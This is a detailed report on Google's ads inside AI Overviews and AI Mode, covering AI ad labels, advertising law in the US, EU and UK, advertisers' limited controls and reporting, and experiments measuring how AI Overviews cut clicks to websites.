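The October 2026 test that combined both kinds of product in one carousel made the headings harder to interpret. In one screenshot that Search Engine Roundtable published, the line above the products read only "All products", so a shopper would have to look for a label on each product.

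### The label for ads made with AI

In July 2026, Google introduced a label for ads made with AI. Sharma (2026), in *Expanding AI transparency in ads*, said it would help people understand when an advertiser had used generative AI. The label doesn't show who paid for the ad. According to Google's *AI Transparency in ads*, the menu with the "How this ad was made" section has a separate entry for the payer, "About this advertiser", and another for why Google showed the ad, "Why this ad".

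A "sponsored" label marks payment, while an AI label marks how something was made. An ad that a camera shop writes itself is sponsored but not made with AI, and an unpaid camera recommendation from AI Mode is made with AI but not sponsored. Because Gemini may have written both the ad and the answer in AI Mode, an AI label can't distinguish them. It could add to the confusion if readers took "AI" to mean that the ad was part of the answer.

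In April 2026 Google tested a label that read only "AI" on some mobile search ads, and clicking the label did nothing, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests AI Label On Search Ads* (2026). A newer version reads "AI Disclosure: Ad created or edited with AI", as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Disclosure* on 2 December. The newer label is clearer, partly because it includes the word "Ad".

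According to NDTV, the notice appears on the ad itself in campaigns aimed at the EU, India and New York. All three places require disclosure for certain ads made with AI. The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, PPC Land (2026) reported. Google's *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) discusses labels within images and videos, so it is unclear whether a text explainer by Gemini would get a visible notice.

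The European Advertising Standards Alliance, which represents advertising self-regulators, reasonably warns against labelling every use of AI, because people would stop noticing the labels. It suggests that advertisers consider how much AI they used, how realistic the result is and how much it matters to the consumer's understanding, according to The Legal 500's *When Does An AI-generated Advert Need An AI Label?* (2026). An AI explainer seems a strong candidate for a label under the first and last of these tests, because Gemini writes all of it and shoppers may rely on it when choosing a product.

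An AI label doesn't excuse a misleading ad, either. Mondaq's *AI In Advertising: Do I Need To Label My AI-generated Ad?* makes this point by citing a ruling from the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) against an ad that promised a toy was "like having a real puppy" and used AI-generated pictures that didn't match the toy on sale. Similarly, if an explainer promised that a fragrance refill lasts twice as long as it does, labelling the explainer as AI-written would not make the claim true.

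### US guidance to search engines

In the US, the duty to label search ads comes from the general ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, as no statute deals specifically with labelling them. In June 2013, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff wrote to Google and other search companies to explain how the ban applies to them, updating advice from 2002.

FTC staff based the letters on the expectation that search engines rank ordinary results by relevance, not payment. To avoid deceiving people, staff wrote, a search company should make ads easy to distinguish, using visual cues such as shading or a border as well as a text label. The label should be unambiguous, large enough to notice and close to the ad. Staff also expected these principles to apply as search changed. For instance, a company that read its results aloud should also disclose the ads aloud.

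The sponsored Duolingo entry in Google's list of language apps follows part of this advice, because the entry itself has a text label. But it has few other visual cues to set it apart from the unpaid apps. The sponsored coffee maker has the same weakness.

The letters are staff guidance, so Google would not break the law merely by not following them. The FTC would have to show that the design was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. Evidence on how many people recognise Google's real ads as ads would be central to such a case, and the mock-up experiments would probably not be enough.

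### EU rules on paid ranking

EU law is more specific. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, and since May 2022 these have included giving consumers search results without clearly disclosing paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the directive applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, even one based elsewhere.

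A list written by AI would probably fall under this rule. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology it uses to present them, and a shopper's question to AI Mode can easily be seen as a search. Google would then have to disclose that a sponsored entry was paid for, and any dispute would be about whether a small "Sponsored" tag does so clearly. This is hypothetical for now because Google shows no ads in AI Mode or inside AI Overviews in the EU.

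The Digital Services Act adds further duties, but not all of them clearly apply to Google Search. Article 26 requires online platforms to mark ads prominently and to show who paid for them and why a particular user is seeing them. The act treats search engines as a separate category, so this article doesn't clearly cover Google Search. Article 39 requires very large search engines to keep a public archive of their ads. Researchers could use the archive to study what Google shows, but it wouldn't help a shopper recognise an ad in the middle of an answer.

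The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The act would ban all traders from using online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). This ban could matter for a carousel in which shoppers can't tell paid products from unpaid ones. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect much of the EU.

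The proposal would also require influencers to use the terms "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration" when they disclose payment. This wording rule covers only influencers, so Google could presumably keep "Sponsored". The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the law would not apply until 12 months after it enters into force.

### UK rules and the word "Sponsored"

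The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits companies from misleading consumers by hiding a message's commercial intent. It also bans editorial content that promotes a product without making clear that someone has paid for the promotion. The advertising industry's CAP Code, which the ASA enforces, requires ads to be "obviously identifiable".

"Sponsored" may not meet that standard. Mondaq's *Advertising In ChatGPT* notes that official guidance on the code warns companies against the word as too ambiguous. The ASA has acted against social media ads, especially influencers' posts, for inadequate labels. The article is about OpenAI's ads, which appear below ChatGPT's answers and are visually separate from them. The same label would be harder to defend on Google's Highlighted Answers, which appear within a list of recommendations.

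Under UK rules, the AI company is responsible for keeping ads distinct from its answers, but retailers remain responsible for their ads, according to the same article. UK regulators have taken a similar position on claims written by AI. Mondaq's *AI In Advertising: Regulators Signal That Existing Rules Still Apply* describes a panel discussion where an official from the Competition and Markets Authority said it was largely irrelevant whether a person or an AI had produced a claim. It concludes that accountability stays with the advertiser. A shop might therefore have to answer for an AI explainer that it can't edit or decline. Nobody has tested this, and a shop could reasonably argue that Google wrote the text.

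### The closest ruling so far

No US, EU or UK regulator appears to have ruled on a paid item inside an AI-generated list. The closest decision is from Germany. The media regulators' Commission for Licensing and Supervision found that Google had broken transparency rules and discriminated against other content by placing its own AI Overviews above traditional links, The Decoder reported in *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*. Google had a month to appeal.

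The ruling was about links to journalism, but part of its reasoning could also matter for ads. The commission treated AI answers as Google's own content instead of neutral search results. If consumer regulators took the same view, they might compare a paid product in an AI answer to a paid recommendation in a magazine article. Google would then have to satisfy the rules on advertising within editorial content as well as those on search results.

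## What advertisers can control and measure

Advertisers set their own budgets and decide what to sell, but they can't choose whether their ads appear in an AI answer or elsewhere in Google Search. They also can't see how much they spent in each place or what results they got there.

### What advertisers can control

These are the main controls as of early December 2026:

| What an advertiser might want to do | Is it possible? |
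|---|---|
| Advertise only in AI Overviews or AI Mode | No |
| Stay out of AI answers but keep other search ads | No |
| Bid a different amount for places in AI answers | No |
| Avoid searches that contain certain words | Yes, with negative keywords |
| Avoid searches for certain brands | Yes, with brand exclusions |
| Edit or refuse an AI explainer | No |

Until 28 October, advertisers could mostly keep their ads out of AI answers by using only exact and phrase match keywords. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google then made those keywords eligible for AI answers to directly commercial searches. Exact and phrase match still keep ads away from broader questions, but an advertiser who wants to avoid AI answers altogether would probably have to give up search ads.

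A negative keyword stops an ad from appearing on searches that contain a given word or phrase. A company that sells pool vacuums might use "rental" to avoid people who want to rent one. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's help page says negative keywords and brand exclusions still apply in AI answers. It is less clear whether a negative keyword blocks an ad when the word appears in the answer but not the question. For example, someone might ask how to clean a green pool and AI Mode might suggest a vacuum rental, though the person never typed "rental". Search Engine Journal noted in May that Google had not explained how negative keywords work when its software interprets what a person means.

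AI Max also lets some advertisers limit their ads to searches without any brand name known to Google, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Branded Searches Controls For AI Max*. Advertisers can use AI Brief to list searches to avoid and things their ads should never say. Google has also introduced disclaimers that always appear in an ad, according to Search Engine Journal's *New: AI Brief And Text Disclaimers Come To Google AI Max*. This matters to regulated businesses, which had avoided letting Google choose the landing page because a required legal notice might go missing.

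Some advertisers may get AI Max without choosing it. Google's *About reporting in AI Max for Search campaigns* says that from September 2026 the company would automatically upgrade campaigns that used certain older automated features.

### What Google reports

Google adds the impressions (times an ad appeared), clicks, costs and sales from ads in AI answers to each campaign's totals. TechWyse reported that after Google's marketing event in May, Ginny Marvin told advertisers not to expect detailed figures for AI placements soon.

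The search terms report includes searches from AI answers only in aggregate, and Google may have reworded them. Search Engine Journal suggests two sensible reasons for the rewording: a conversation or photo may not contain one neat search phrase, and people reveal more about themselves in a conversation than in a few keywords. But a paraphrase is less useful to companies in regulated industries, which use the report to check where their ads appeared.

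Kerhoas (2026), in *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports*, analysed more than 400 Google Ads accounts and found no clear shift toward longer searches. Questions in AI Mode are much longer than traditional searches, so a shift might be expected if the reports listed them as people typed them. The shift could be absent because the questions are reworded in the reports, or because AI Mode shows few ads.

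Google gives website owners more data than it gives advertisers. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced separate figures in June for how often a site appears in AI features. By early December, Google had added clicks and click rates, according to International Business Times' *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The report combines AI Overviews with AI Mode and leaves out individual searches, which Google says it can't reveal for privacy reasons. Even a combined total like this would help advertisers. A technical obstacle seems unlikely, since Google already has to record every paid click to charge for it.

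Google is testing a report that shows selected US retailers how their products perform in AI Mode and AI Overviews (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Merchant Center AI Performance Insights For AI Mode & AI Overviews*, 2026). The report seems to cover brand visibility, not what ads cost or how much they sell.

### Why pooled results can mislead

Suppose the pool-vacuum company makes $30 on each sale before advertising costs and pays $2 a click everywhere. Its ads appear equally often in AI answers and on ordinary results pages:

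| | Ordinary results | AI answers | What Google reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Clicks | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Sales | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Advertising cost | $1,200 | $800 | $2,000 |
| Cost per sale | $20 | $40 | $25 |
| Profit or loss | $600 | –$200 | $400 |

The company sees only the last column. At $25 a sale, the campaign looks profitable, so the company might raise its budget even though it loses $10 on every sale from an AI answer.

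The opposite result would fit the same totals. If the AI answers had produced 60 sales and the ordinary results 20, Google would still report 80 sales at $25 each, but the AI answers would have cost about $13 a sale and the ordinary results $60. The advertiser can't tell from its report which happened.

Search Engine Journal's *Google's 10-Q Says CPCs Rose 4%* recommends two kinds of test. An advertiser can split a campaign in half for four to six weeks and use broad match in only one half. This shows whether broad match is profitable, but broad match also brings in more ordinary searches, so the result isn't specific to AI answers. An advertiser can also stop its ads in some regions and compare sales with regions where they continue. This is a good way to measure how many sales the ads cause, but it covers all of the company's Google Search ads, not just those in AI answers.

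### How often ads appear with AI answers

Outside firms can collect AI answers and count the ads. They have published three figures for AI Mode in the US, one of them far lower than the other two:

| Who measured | What they looked at | When | Share with ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adthena | About 850,000 tracked queries | April to June 2026 | 5.8% |
| SE Ranking | 50,032 commercial keywords in 20 industries | 30 June 2026 | 29.45%, text ads only |
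| Similarweb | Queries it considered "ad-eligible" | August 2026 | Nearly 30% |

All three firms sell data or software to marketers, so they benefit when companies worry about what they can't see in Google's reports. Their choice of searches probably explains much of the difference between their figures. If about a fifth of Adthena's queries were as likely to trigger ads as the keywords SE Ranking deliberately picked, and the rest never showed ads, the share of Adthena's queries with ads would be close to 5.8 percent. None of the figures is an estimate for all AI Mode searches, because nobody outside Google has a random sample of them.

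Industries also differ widely from the average. In the second quarter, Adthena found no ads for legal services or banking, and healthcare made up only 0.38 percent of the ads it recorded. However, the financial comparison sites NerdWallet and LendingTree were among the most visible advertisers in its August sample, so Google's ban on finance ads inside AI Overviews doesn't seem to apply in the same way to AI Mode. Searches for a brand's own name rarely triggered ads, so companies that use search advertising mainly to protect their names may hardly appear.

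The best recent evidence for AI Overviews covers ads anywhere on the same page. *AI Overviews are expanding across commercial intent search* (Yudina and Skopec, 2026), a study for Semrush, another search-software company, covers more than 600,000 US desktop keywords between November 2025 and April 2026. Ads and overviews appeared together about twice as often as a year earlier. The share of results pages with an overview grew by 71 percent for searches that compare or research products, but fell by 5 percent for searches by people ready to buy. These figures are relative changes and don't show how many ads were inside the overviews.

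### Paid click rates with and without an overview

Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) is the largest published comparison of paid click rates. It covers 53 brands, 5.47 million queries and 296.9 million ad impressions from January 2025 to February 2026. Seer is a marketing agency that advises companies on search, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

| Share of ad impressions that led to a click | January 2025 | February 2026 |
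|---|---|---|
| Searches with an AI Overview | 14.64% | 16.21% |
| Searches without one | 25.98% | 21.85% |

In February 2026, people clicked on ads about a quarter less often when the search had an AI Overview. The gap had halved since January 2025, mostly because the click rate fell on searches without overviews. Something besides the overviews was evidently affecting paid clicks.

These results are much milder than those of Seer's previous study, which covered only informational searches and had only 1.1 million ad impressions. As PPC Land reported, that study found that the paid click rate on searches with overviews fell by 68 percent between June 2024 and September 2025, including a drop from about 11 to 3 percent in July 2025 alone. In the newer data, the rate fell only from 14.17 to 13.78 percent that July. The two samples aren't directly comparable, but the newer one gives little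 reason to think that paid clicks collapsed in general.

Neither study can show that overviews caused the lower click rates, because searches with an overview differ from searches without one. Seer found overviews on 36 percent of informational queries but only 5 percent of transactional ones, such as searches for a local shop. Suppose people click on ads in 10 percent of informational searches and 25 percent of transactional ones, whether or not an overview appears. With equal numbers of both kinds of search, the paid click rate would be about 12 percent with an overview and 19 percent without. That gap would come entirely from the mix of searches, yet it is larger than the one Seer found in February.

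Comparing only informational queries removes part of this problem, and Seer still found a gap. Over 2025, the paid click rate averaged 19.75 percent without an overview, 15.74 percent when the overview cited the advertiser's website and 11.19 percent when it didn't. But informational queries also vary. Overviews appeared on 95 percent of those that compared two things and 27 percent of those with a single word, and people may click on ads at different rates for each type. Better-known brands are also more likely to be cited, which could explain why their ads got more clicks. Seer says it can't claim causation.

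Seer's method adds further uncertainty. It labelled each query according to its latest snapshot of the results page and applied that label to every earlier month, so some searches counted as having an overview in January 2025 may not have had one until much later. Seer also kept only queries with complete data for every month of 2025, which probably excluded many of the long, unusual questions that people ask AI. It did not separate ads inside an overview from those above or below it. Researchers studying sponsored clicks have avoided the problem of comparing different searches by randomly hiding overviews from some people.

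A lower click rate also doesn't necessarily make advertising less profitable. An advertiser that gets fewer clicks pays for fewer, so if the price of a click stays the same, its cost per sale rises only when the people who still click are less likely to buy. Search Engine Journal's column argues otherwise, claiming that an ad pushed below an overview costs more per sale even at the same price per click. The advertiser does lose volume, which may matter more to a small business that depends on Google for customers.

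### Google's case and the advertisers' reply

Google argues that people ask too many different questions for any advertiser to list in advance, so it recommends letting its software find suitable searches and set the bids. At the May event, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, told marketers, "You handle the strategy and define your goals. AI handles the optimization."

Automated bidding could in principle solve the pool-vacuum company's problem. People who clicked ads in AI answers bought half as often, so the software could aim to pay $1 a click there instead of $2. Each sale would then cost $20 in both places, and the company would have less need for separate figures. But it would have to trust that the software was doing this, because it couldn't check using the pooled report.

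Google also says on its marketing site, Think with Google, that advertisers that adopt AI Max get 27 percent more conversions (sales or other desired results) than campaigns that mostly use exact and phrase match, at a similar cost per conversion. If the two groups are different advertisers, those that chose AI Max might have done better anyway. The figure also covers whole Search campaigns, so it doesn't show that ads in AI answers earn back their cost.

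Google said on a help page in July that ads in AI Overviews were at an early stage and that its reports focus on "what will be most actionable". This makes some sense, because an advertiser has fewer uses for separate results when it can't bid separately for AI answers, but Google set that limit. The pool-vacuum company could still act on separate figures by tightening its match settings or moving part of its budget elsewhere.

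Some advertisers are content to judge a campaign by its total sales, especially if they already leave most decisions to Google's software. Others want more control. Max Anderson, who runs the company OnlyFinder, told The New York Times that his ads often appear below an AI Overview or not at all. According to Search Engine Journal, he wants to buy guaranteed places in overviews so that his business could "predictably play there".

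Agencies have similar complaints about reporting. Katya Constantine, who runs the agency DigiShopGirl Media, told Digiday that she could see the overall effect of AI Max but that Google had not yet provided a breakdown for AI placements. Another executive said clients "don't trust that AI built by media owners will deliver" the growth they want.

Phil Case of Max Connect Digital said agencies "forced Google's hand" over Performance Max, which also began with very little reporting. Google may feel less urgency this time, because none of the 13 agency executives Digiday interviewed said clients were withdrawing money over the lack of transparency.

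## How AI answers change clicks on other websites

When an AI Overview answers a question, some people no longer need to open a website. The best evidence of the size of this effect is an experiment that hid overviews from a random group of people. Overviews cut clicks on organic results by about 40 percent, with no measurable change in clicks on ads. Because the group was chosen at random, this estimate doesn't depend on comparing different kinds of search.

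### The experiment

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the US who searched with Google on a desktop computer and used only the Chrome browser. Each person installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension put people into three groups at random:

- 396 people used Google as usual.
- 374 people saw no AI Overviews, because the extension removed them and moved the results up to fill the space.
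- 295 people got AI Mode whenever they searched.

The extension recorded the overviews it removed, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search in the first two groups. More than 95 percent of the people in those groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so few can have behaved differently because they knew what was being tested.

Agarwal and Sen published a draft in April and revised it in June. The table shows figures from both versions, with the June figures taken from PPC Land's report. It covers only searches for which Google had an overview to show.

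| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search, April draft | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Organic clicks per search, June revision | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Zero-click searches, April draft | 72% | 54% |
| Zero-click searches, June revision | 73% | 54% |

Google's AI Overviews reduced organic clicks by 39.8 percent and increased zero-click searches by 34.5 percent, according to the abstract of the latest version of *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026). Zero-click searches here are those without an organic click, including searches where the user clicked only on an ad.

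On searches that had no overview to hide, the first two groups clicked at about the same rate (0.63 and 0.66 times per search in the April draft), which suggests that the extension wasn't changing how people searched. Agarwal and Sen swapped the groups after the two weeks, and people again clicked more when they couldn't see overviews, Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*.

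*AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026) registered its plan the day before the experiment started, with clicks among the main outcomes. The experiment had fewer participants than the 1,500 planned. But the researchers had calculated that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks, so the shortfall hardly matters for the main result.

The sample is a bigger limitation. Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and had to browse the web fairly actively. The experiment also left out phones, where an overview can fill the whole screen.

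### Which clicks disappeared

Almost all of the lost clicks came from searches with the overview at the top of the page. In the April draft, people made 0.32 organic clicks per search on those searches when they saw the overview and 0.60 when they didn't. When the overview was further down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. The first organic result lost the most clicks, from 0.23 per search down to 0.12.

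The experiment can't confirm whether an overview's position itself affects clicks, because Google chose the positions. Google might put overviews lower on searches where people are likely to want a website anyway. The more obvious explanation is that people read whatever comes first and stop once they have an answer. If so, Google could restore many of the clicks by moving overviews down the page. Testing this would require varying the position at random. There were also fairly few lower overviews to study, since more than 87 percent were at the top in the June revision.

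The effect also varied by type of search. About 71 percent of the searches were informational, and on those an overview reduced clicks to websites by 0.26 per search. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect on navigational searches, where someone wants a particular site, or on transactional ones, where they want to buy or do something. This makes sense, since a summary can replace a page about the causes of back pain but not a bank's login page.

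However, few searches in those two categories had overviews. Google showed them for 53 percent of informational searches, 15 percent of navigational ones and 6 percent of transactional ones, according to *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026). Transactional searches made up only 12 percent of the sample, so roughly 500 of the 68,089 searches in the June revision were transactional and had an overview. That is too few to conclude that overviews don't affect visits to online shops.

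Overviews reduced clicks more among people over 37, who made about 0.32 fewer clicks per affected search, than among younger people, who made 0.18 fewer. The effect was also larger for people comfortable using AI tools. If more people become comfortable with these tools, the loss of clicks could grow, although people could also learn to scroll past the overviews.

### Clicks on ads

People clicked on sponsored links about 0.02 times per affected search, whether or not they saw the overview. This is the only randomised evidence on paid clicks described so far, and it is much weaker than the result for organic clicks. The April draft covers about 29,000 affected searches, or about 600 paid clicks at that rate. A cut of a quarter, about the gap Seer Interactive found in its comparison, would have lowered the rate from 0.02 to 0.015. Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that they might have missed smaller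 effects like this.

The draft also doesn't explain how the experiment counted ads inside an overview. If the extension removed those ads along with the overview, similar ad-click totals in the two groups could hide a shift, with people clicking less on the ads around the overview and more on those inside it. Any such shift was probably tiny, because Adthena had found hardly any ads inside overviews two months earlier. With so few of these ads, the experiment also provides almost no evidence about how they perform.

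Paid clicks might hold up better than organic ones because an overview at the top of the organic results pushes down all of them but not the ads above it. Google still shows such ads on some pages with overviews, according to the audit *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026).

### The effect across all searches

Most searches in the experiment had no overview, so the fall in total clicks was much smaller than 40 percent. The April draft gives enough figures to work it out:

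| | Share of searches | Clicks per search, Google as usual | Clicks per search, overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google had an overview to show | 42% | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google had no overview to show | 58% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All searches | 100% | 0.52 | 0.64 |

With overviews, the average falls from 0.64 to 0.52 clicks per search, or by about 19 percent. This probably overstates the effect a little, because the group with overviews hidden also clicked slightly more on searches that had no overview. Hiding overviews can't directly have caused that difference, which was small enough to be chance. If both groups had averaged 0.63 clicks on those searches, the average would have fallen from 0.62 to 0.52, or by about 16 percent. The drop in the June figures is also about 16 percent.

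The total loss of clicks depends on how often Google shows AI Overviews. If it showed them on 60 percent of searches and each had the same effect, clicks would fall by about 22 percent. People might be keener to visit a website on the additional searches, which would make the loss smaller.

### Whether people missed the overviews

Taking away the overviews sent more people to websites, but at the end of the two weeks both groups gave Google almost identical ratings. They averaged about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, the quality of its information and how easy it was to find things.

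Agarwal's explanation, in the interview with Seufert, is that people use an overview when it is the first thing they see but are equally content with links when it isn't there. He also warned against reading too much into the ratings, because people would hardly remember two weeks later that an overview might have saved them a few seconds on a search. Measuring how long people took to find an answer would test convenience better.

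Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University published a similar experiment in August 2026, described in Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*. They tracked the searches of about 1,100 people for seven days. Their extension hid 90 percent of overviews on the first day, but it stopped working after Google changed the code of its pages. Overall, it hid about half of the overviews.

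People in that group still clicked on more websites, and the researchers detected no change in participants' feelings about Google. Because the group still saw half of the overviews, the effect on clicks probably looked smaller than it was. The finding about feelings is also less informative, because participants had less reason to feel differently about Google.

### What AI Mode does to clicks

Both experiments suggest that AI Mode sends even fewer people to other websites. In Agarwal and Sen's April draft, people in the AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for those who used Google as usual. They clicked on no organic result in 70 percent of searches, compared with 60 percent. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search and included every click after a follow-up question, which should have made AI Mode look better.

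The researchers treat the result as exploratory because many people left the AI Mode group. Some uninstalled the extension, and others found a way to make Google show plain web results. If people who like opening websites were the most likely to quit, those who stayed would have clicked less even on an ordinary results page, and the comparison would exaggerate the effect of AI Mode.

The people who stayed also rated Google 0.9 to 1.2 points lower than the people who used it as usual did, according to PPC Land. In the second experiment, people sent to AI Mode gave Google lower ratings, searched with it less and were more likely to try Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo.

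Google says that people enjoy using AI Mode. The experiments don't really contradict this, because participants had to use AI Mode for every search, even when they already had a website in mind. Someone who chooses AI Mode for a long question about a holiday and uses the ordinary results page for everything else might be satisfied. Whether that person would click more than the participants did is unknown.

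### Visits to Wikipedia

The experiments covered short periods and about a thousand people each. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) covers hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles over 13 months. Google made overviews a default part of search in the US in May 2024 but didn't start doing so in the European Union until 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore compared search engine visits to English articles with search engine visits to the German and French versions of the same articles.

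| Average monthly visits per article from search engines | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, in the comparison with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | –15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | –10.8% |
| English, in the comparison with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | –15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | –11.5% |

Visits fell in all three languages, so something other than overviews must have caused part of the decline. English articles kept 84.3 percent of their earlier visits and German ones kept 89.2 percent, a ratio of 0.945, so English visits fell by 5.45 percent relative to German ones. The same calculation with French as the comparison gives 4.82 percent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that this meant about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia a month. An earlier version of their paper put the fall at about 15 percent, and some researchers still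 cite that figure.

The 5 percent fall and the experiment's 40 percent can both be right, because the 5 percent covers all visits from search engines, including those from searches that never had an overview. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. If the whole fall came from American readers, their visits dropped by about 13 percent. An effect of 40 percent per overview would produce that drop if overviews appeared on about a third of the American searches that would otherwise have led to Wikipedia. This is a rough calculation, partly because Google extended overviews to Britain, India and other countries in August 2024.

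Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest two other possible reasons for the difference: Wikipedia may lose less than a typical website, and the people who joined the experiment were unusually active and knowledgeable.

They assume that English visits would have followed the same path as German and French ones if Google had not introduced overviews. Anything else that affected English readers more after May 2024, such as a faster switch to chatbots, would be mistaken for an effect of overviews. The visits followed similar paths in the five months before May, which supports the assumption. But there is little room for error, because the result would stop being statistically clear if visits had then drifted apart for other reasons by more than about 40 percent of the largest difference seen before May, or 35 percent for French.

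### What people do after seeing an overview

The most widely quoted figures come from the Pew Research Center. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to a results page with an AI Overview and in 15 percent of visits to one without. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits with an overview, compared with 16 percent without.

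People were therefore about 47 percent less likely to click when there was an overview, which is close to the experiment's result. As with Seer's comparison, some of the gap may come from differences between the searches, since overviews appeared more often on long searches and on ones phrased as questions. The difference remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for features like these and for each person's habits, but they did not adjust for what people were trying to do. For example, somebody who types "facebook" to get to Facebook will nearly always click and rarely see an overview.

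They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, at least ten days after the searches, so they may have recorded overviews that people never saw and missed some that people did see. Google said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. That criticism had some basis when the study was the only evidence of its kind, but it carries less weight now that a randomised experiment has found an effect of similar size.

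Studies differ much more in how often people click overall than in how much overviews change clicking. Without an overview, people clicked in 15 percent of visits in the Pew data but in about 46 percent of affected searches in the experiment. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that 31.1 percent of Google searches on US desktop computers led to a visit to an outside website.

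Much of the difference between the studies' click rates comes from what each study counted. Chapekis and colleagues counted every visit to a results page, including repeat visits for the same search, and looked only at the next thing the person did. Someone who opened the same results page twice and clicked once would have clicked in 50 percent of visits but 100 percent of searches. The experiment also selected people who browsed actively. Comparing searches with and without overviews within one study is therefore safer than comparing percentages from different studies.

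Few people click on the links that Google puts inside overviews. In the Pew data, they did so in only 1 percent of visits to a page with an overview. Because people rarely clicked on anything on these pages, that was still about one click in nine. Agarwal and Sen report a fairly close share in the experiment, where these links produced about 8 percent of all clicks.

### More comments on Reddit

Some websites may gain from overviews. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) studied Reddit's discussion communities. Google's overviews can cite most of these communities but not the adult ones, while its organic results include both. After Google extended overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the ordinary communities rose 12.0 percent and the number of commenters rose 12.4 percent, both relative to the adult communities.

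Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the type of content. An overview can fully answer a factual question, such as what the capital of France is, so nobody needs to visit the source. It can't fully answer what living in Paris is like, and a link to a discussion may lead people to read it and join in. Comments increased 2.3 times as much in communities based on personal experience as in those based on facts.

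These results are consistent with the fall in clicks, because a community could get more comments from fewer readers. Reddit is also unusual because it is one of the websites that overviews cite most often, and it has an agreement to share its data with Google. An experiment that counts clicks on all websites can find a large average fall even if a few sites gain clicks.

The comparison is imperfect because adult communities differ from the others in many ways, and anything else that helped ordinary communities after August 2024 would look like an effect of overviews. Americans had also seen overviews since May, so the "before" period already included some of the effect.

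The extra benefit for communities based on experience largely disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who can ask the AI follow-up questions need to read the discussion less. This finding is tentative because their data end in July 2025, weeks after AI Mode reached the general US public.

### Google's claim that the lost clicks were worth little

Google's main reply is that overviews remove the least valuable visits. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that Google was sending websites slightly more "quality clicks" than a year earlier. She defined these as clicks where the person doesn't quickly go back to the results.

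Reid has since called the missing visits "bounce clicks", saying that people who want a single fact now get it from the overview instead of opening a page and returning to Google, while people who want to read more still click. Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* notes that she gave no supporting data in her article or in two later interviews. When reporters asked Google for evidence in May 2025, a representative said it had "no data to share", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands AI Search Links Without New Click Data*.

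The experiment directly tests Reid's explanation. Suppose 100 searches lead to 62 clicks without overviews, 31 of them bounces, and to 37 clicks with overviews. If all 25 missing clicks were bounces, 6 bounces would remain, and the bounce rate would fall from 50 to 16 percent.

In the June revision of their paper, Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the two groups in how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left a website within ten seconds without doing anything there, or how long they stayed. The visits that overviews prevented seem to have been about as engaged as the ones that remained.

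This is good evidence against the claim that overviews mainly remove bounces, but it doesn't rule out every version of Google's argument. Sen told Seufert that the researchers couldn't see whether people bought anything, and that too few people clicked links inside overviews to test those clicks separately. Google compares one year with the next, so the average quality of clicks could have risen for reasons other than overviews, such as better ranking of organic results.

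Even a true bounce can benefit a website. Reid's example of a question that needs no click is the date of the next full moon. If someone opened an astronomy site for the date and left after eight seconds, the visit would count as a bounce, but the site would still have had a visitor and perhaps shown an ad.

### Google's claim that total traffic is stable

Reid also wrote in August 2025 that total organic clicks from Google had been "relatively stable" compared with the year before. She attributed this to people searching more because of AI and seeing more links on each page. If clicks per search fell by 16 percent, searches would have to rise by about 19 percent to keep total clicks the same.

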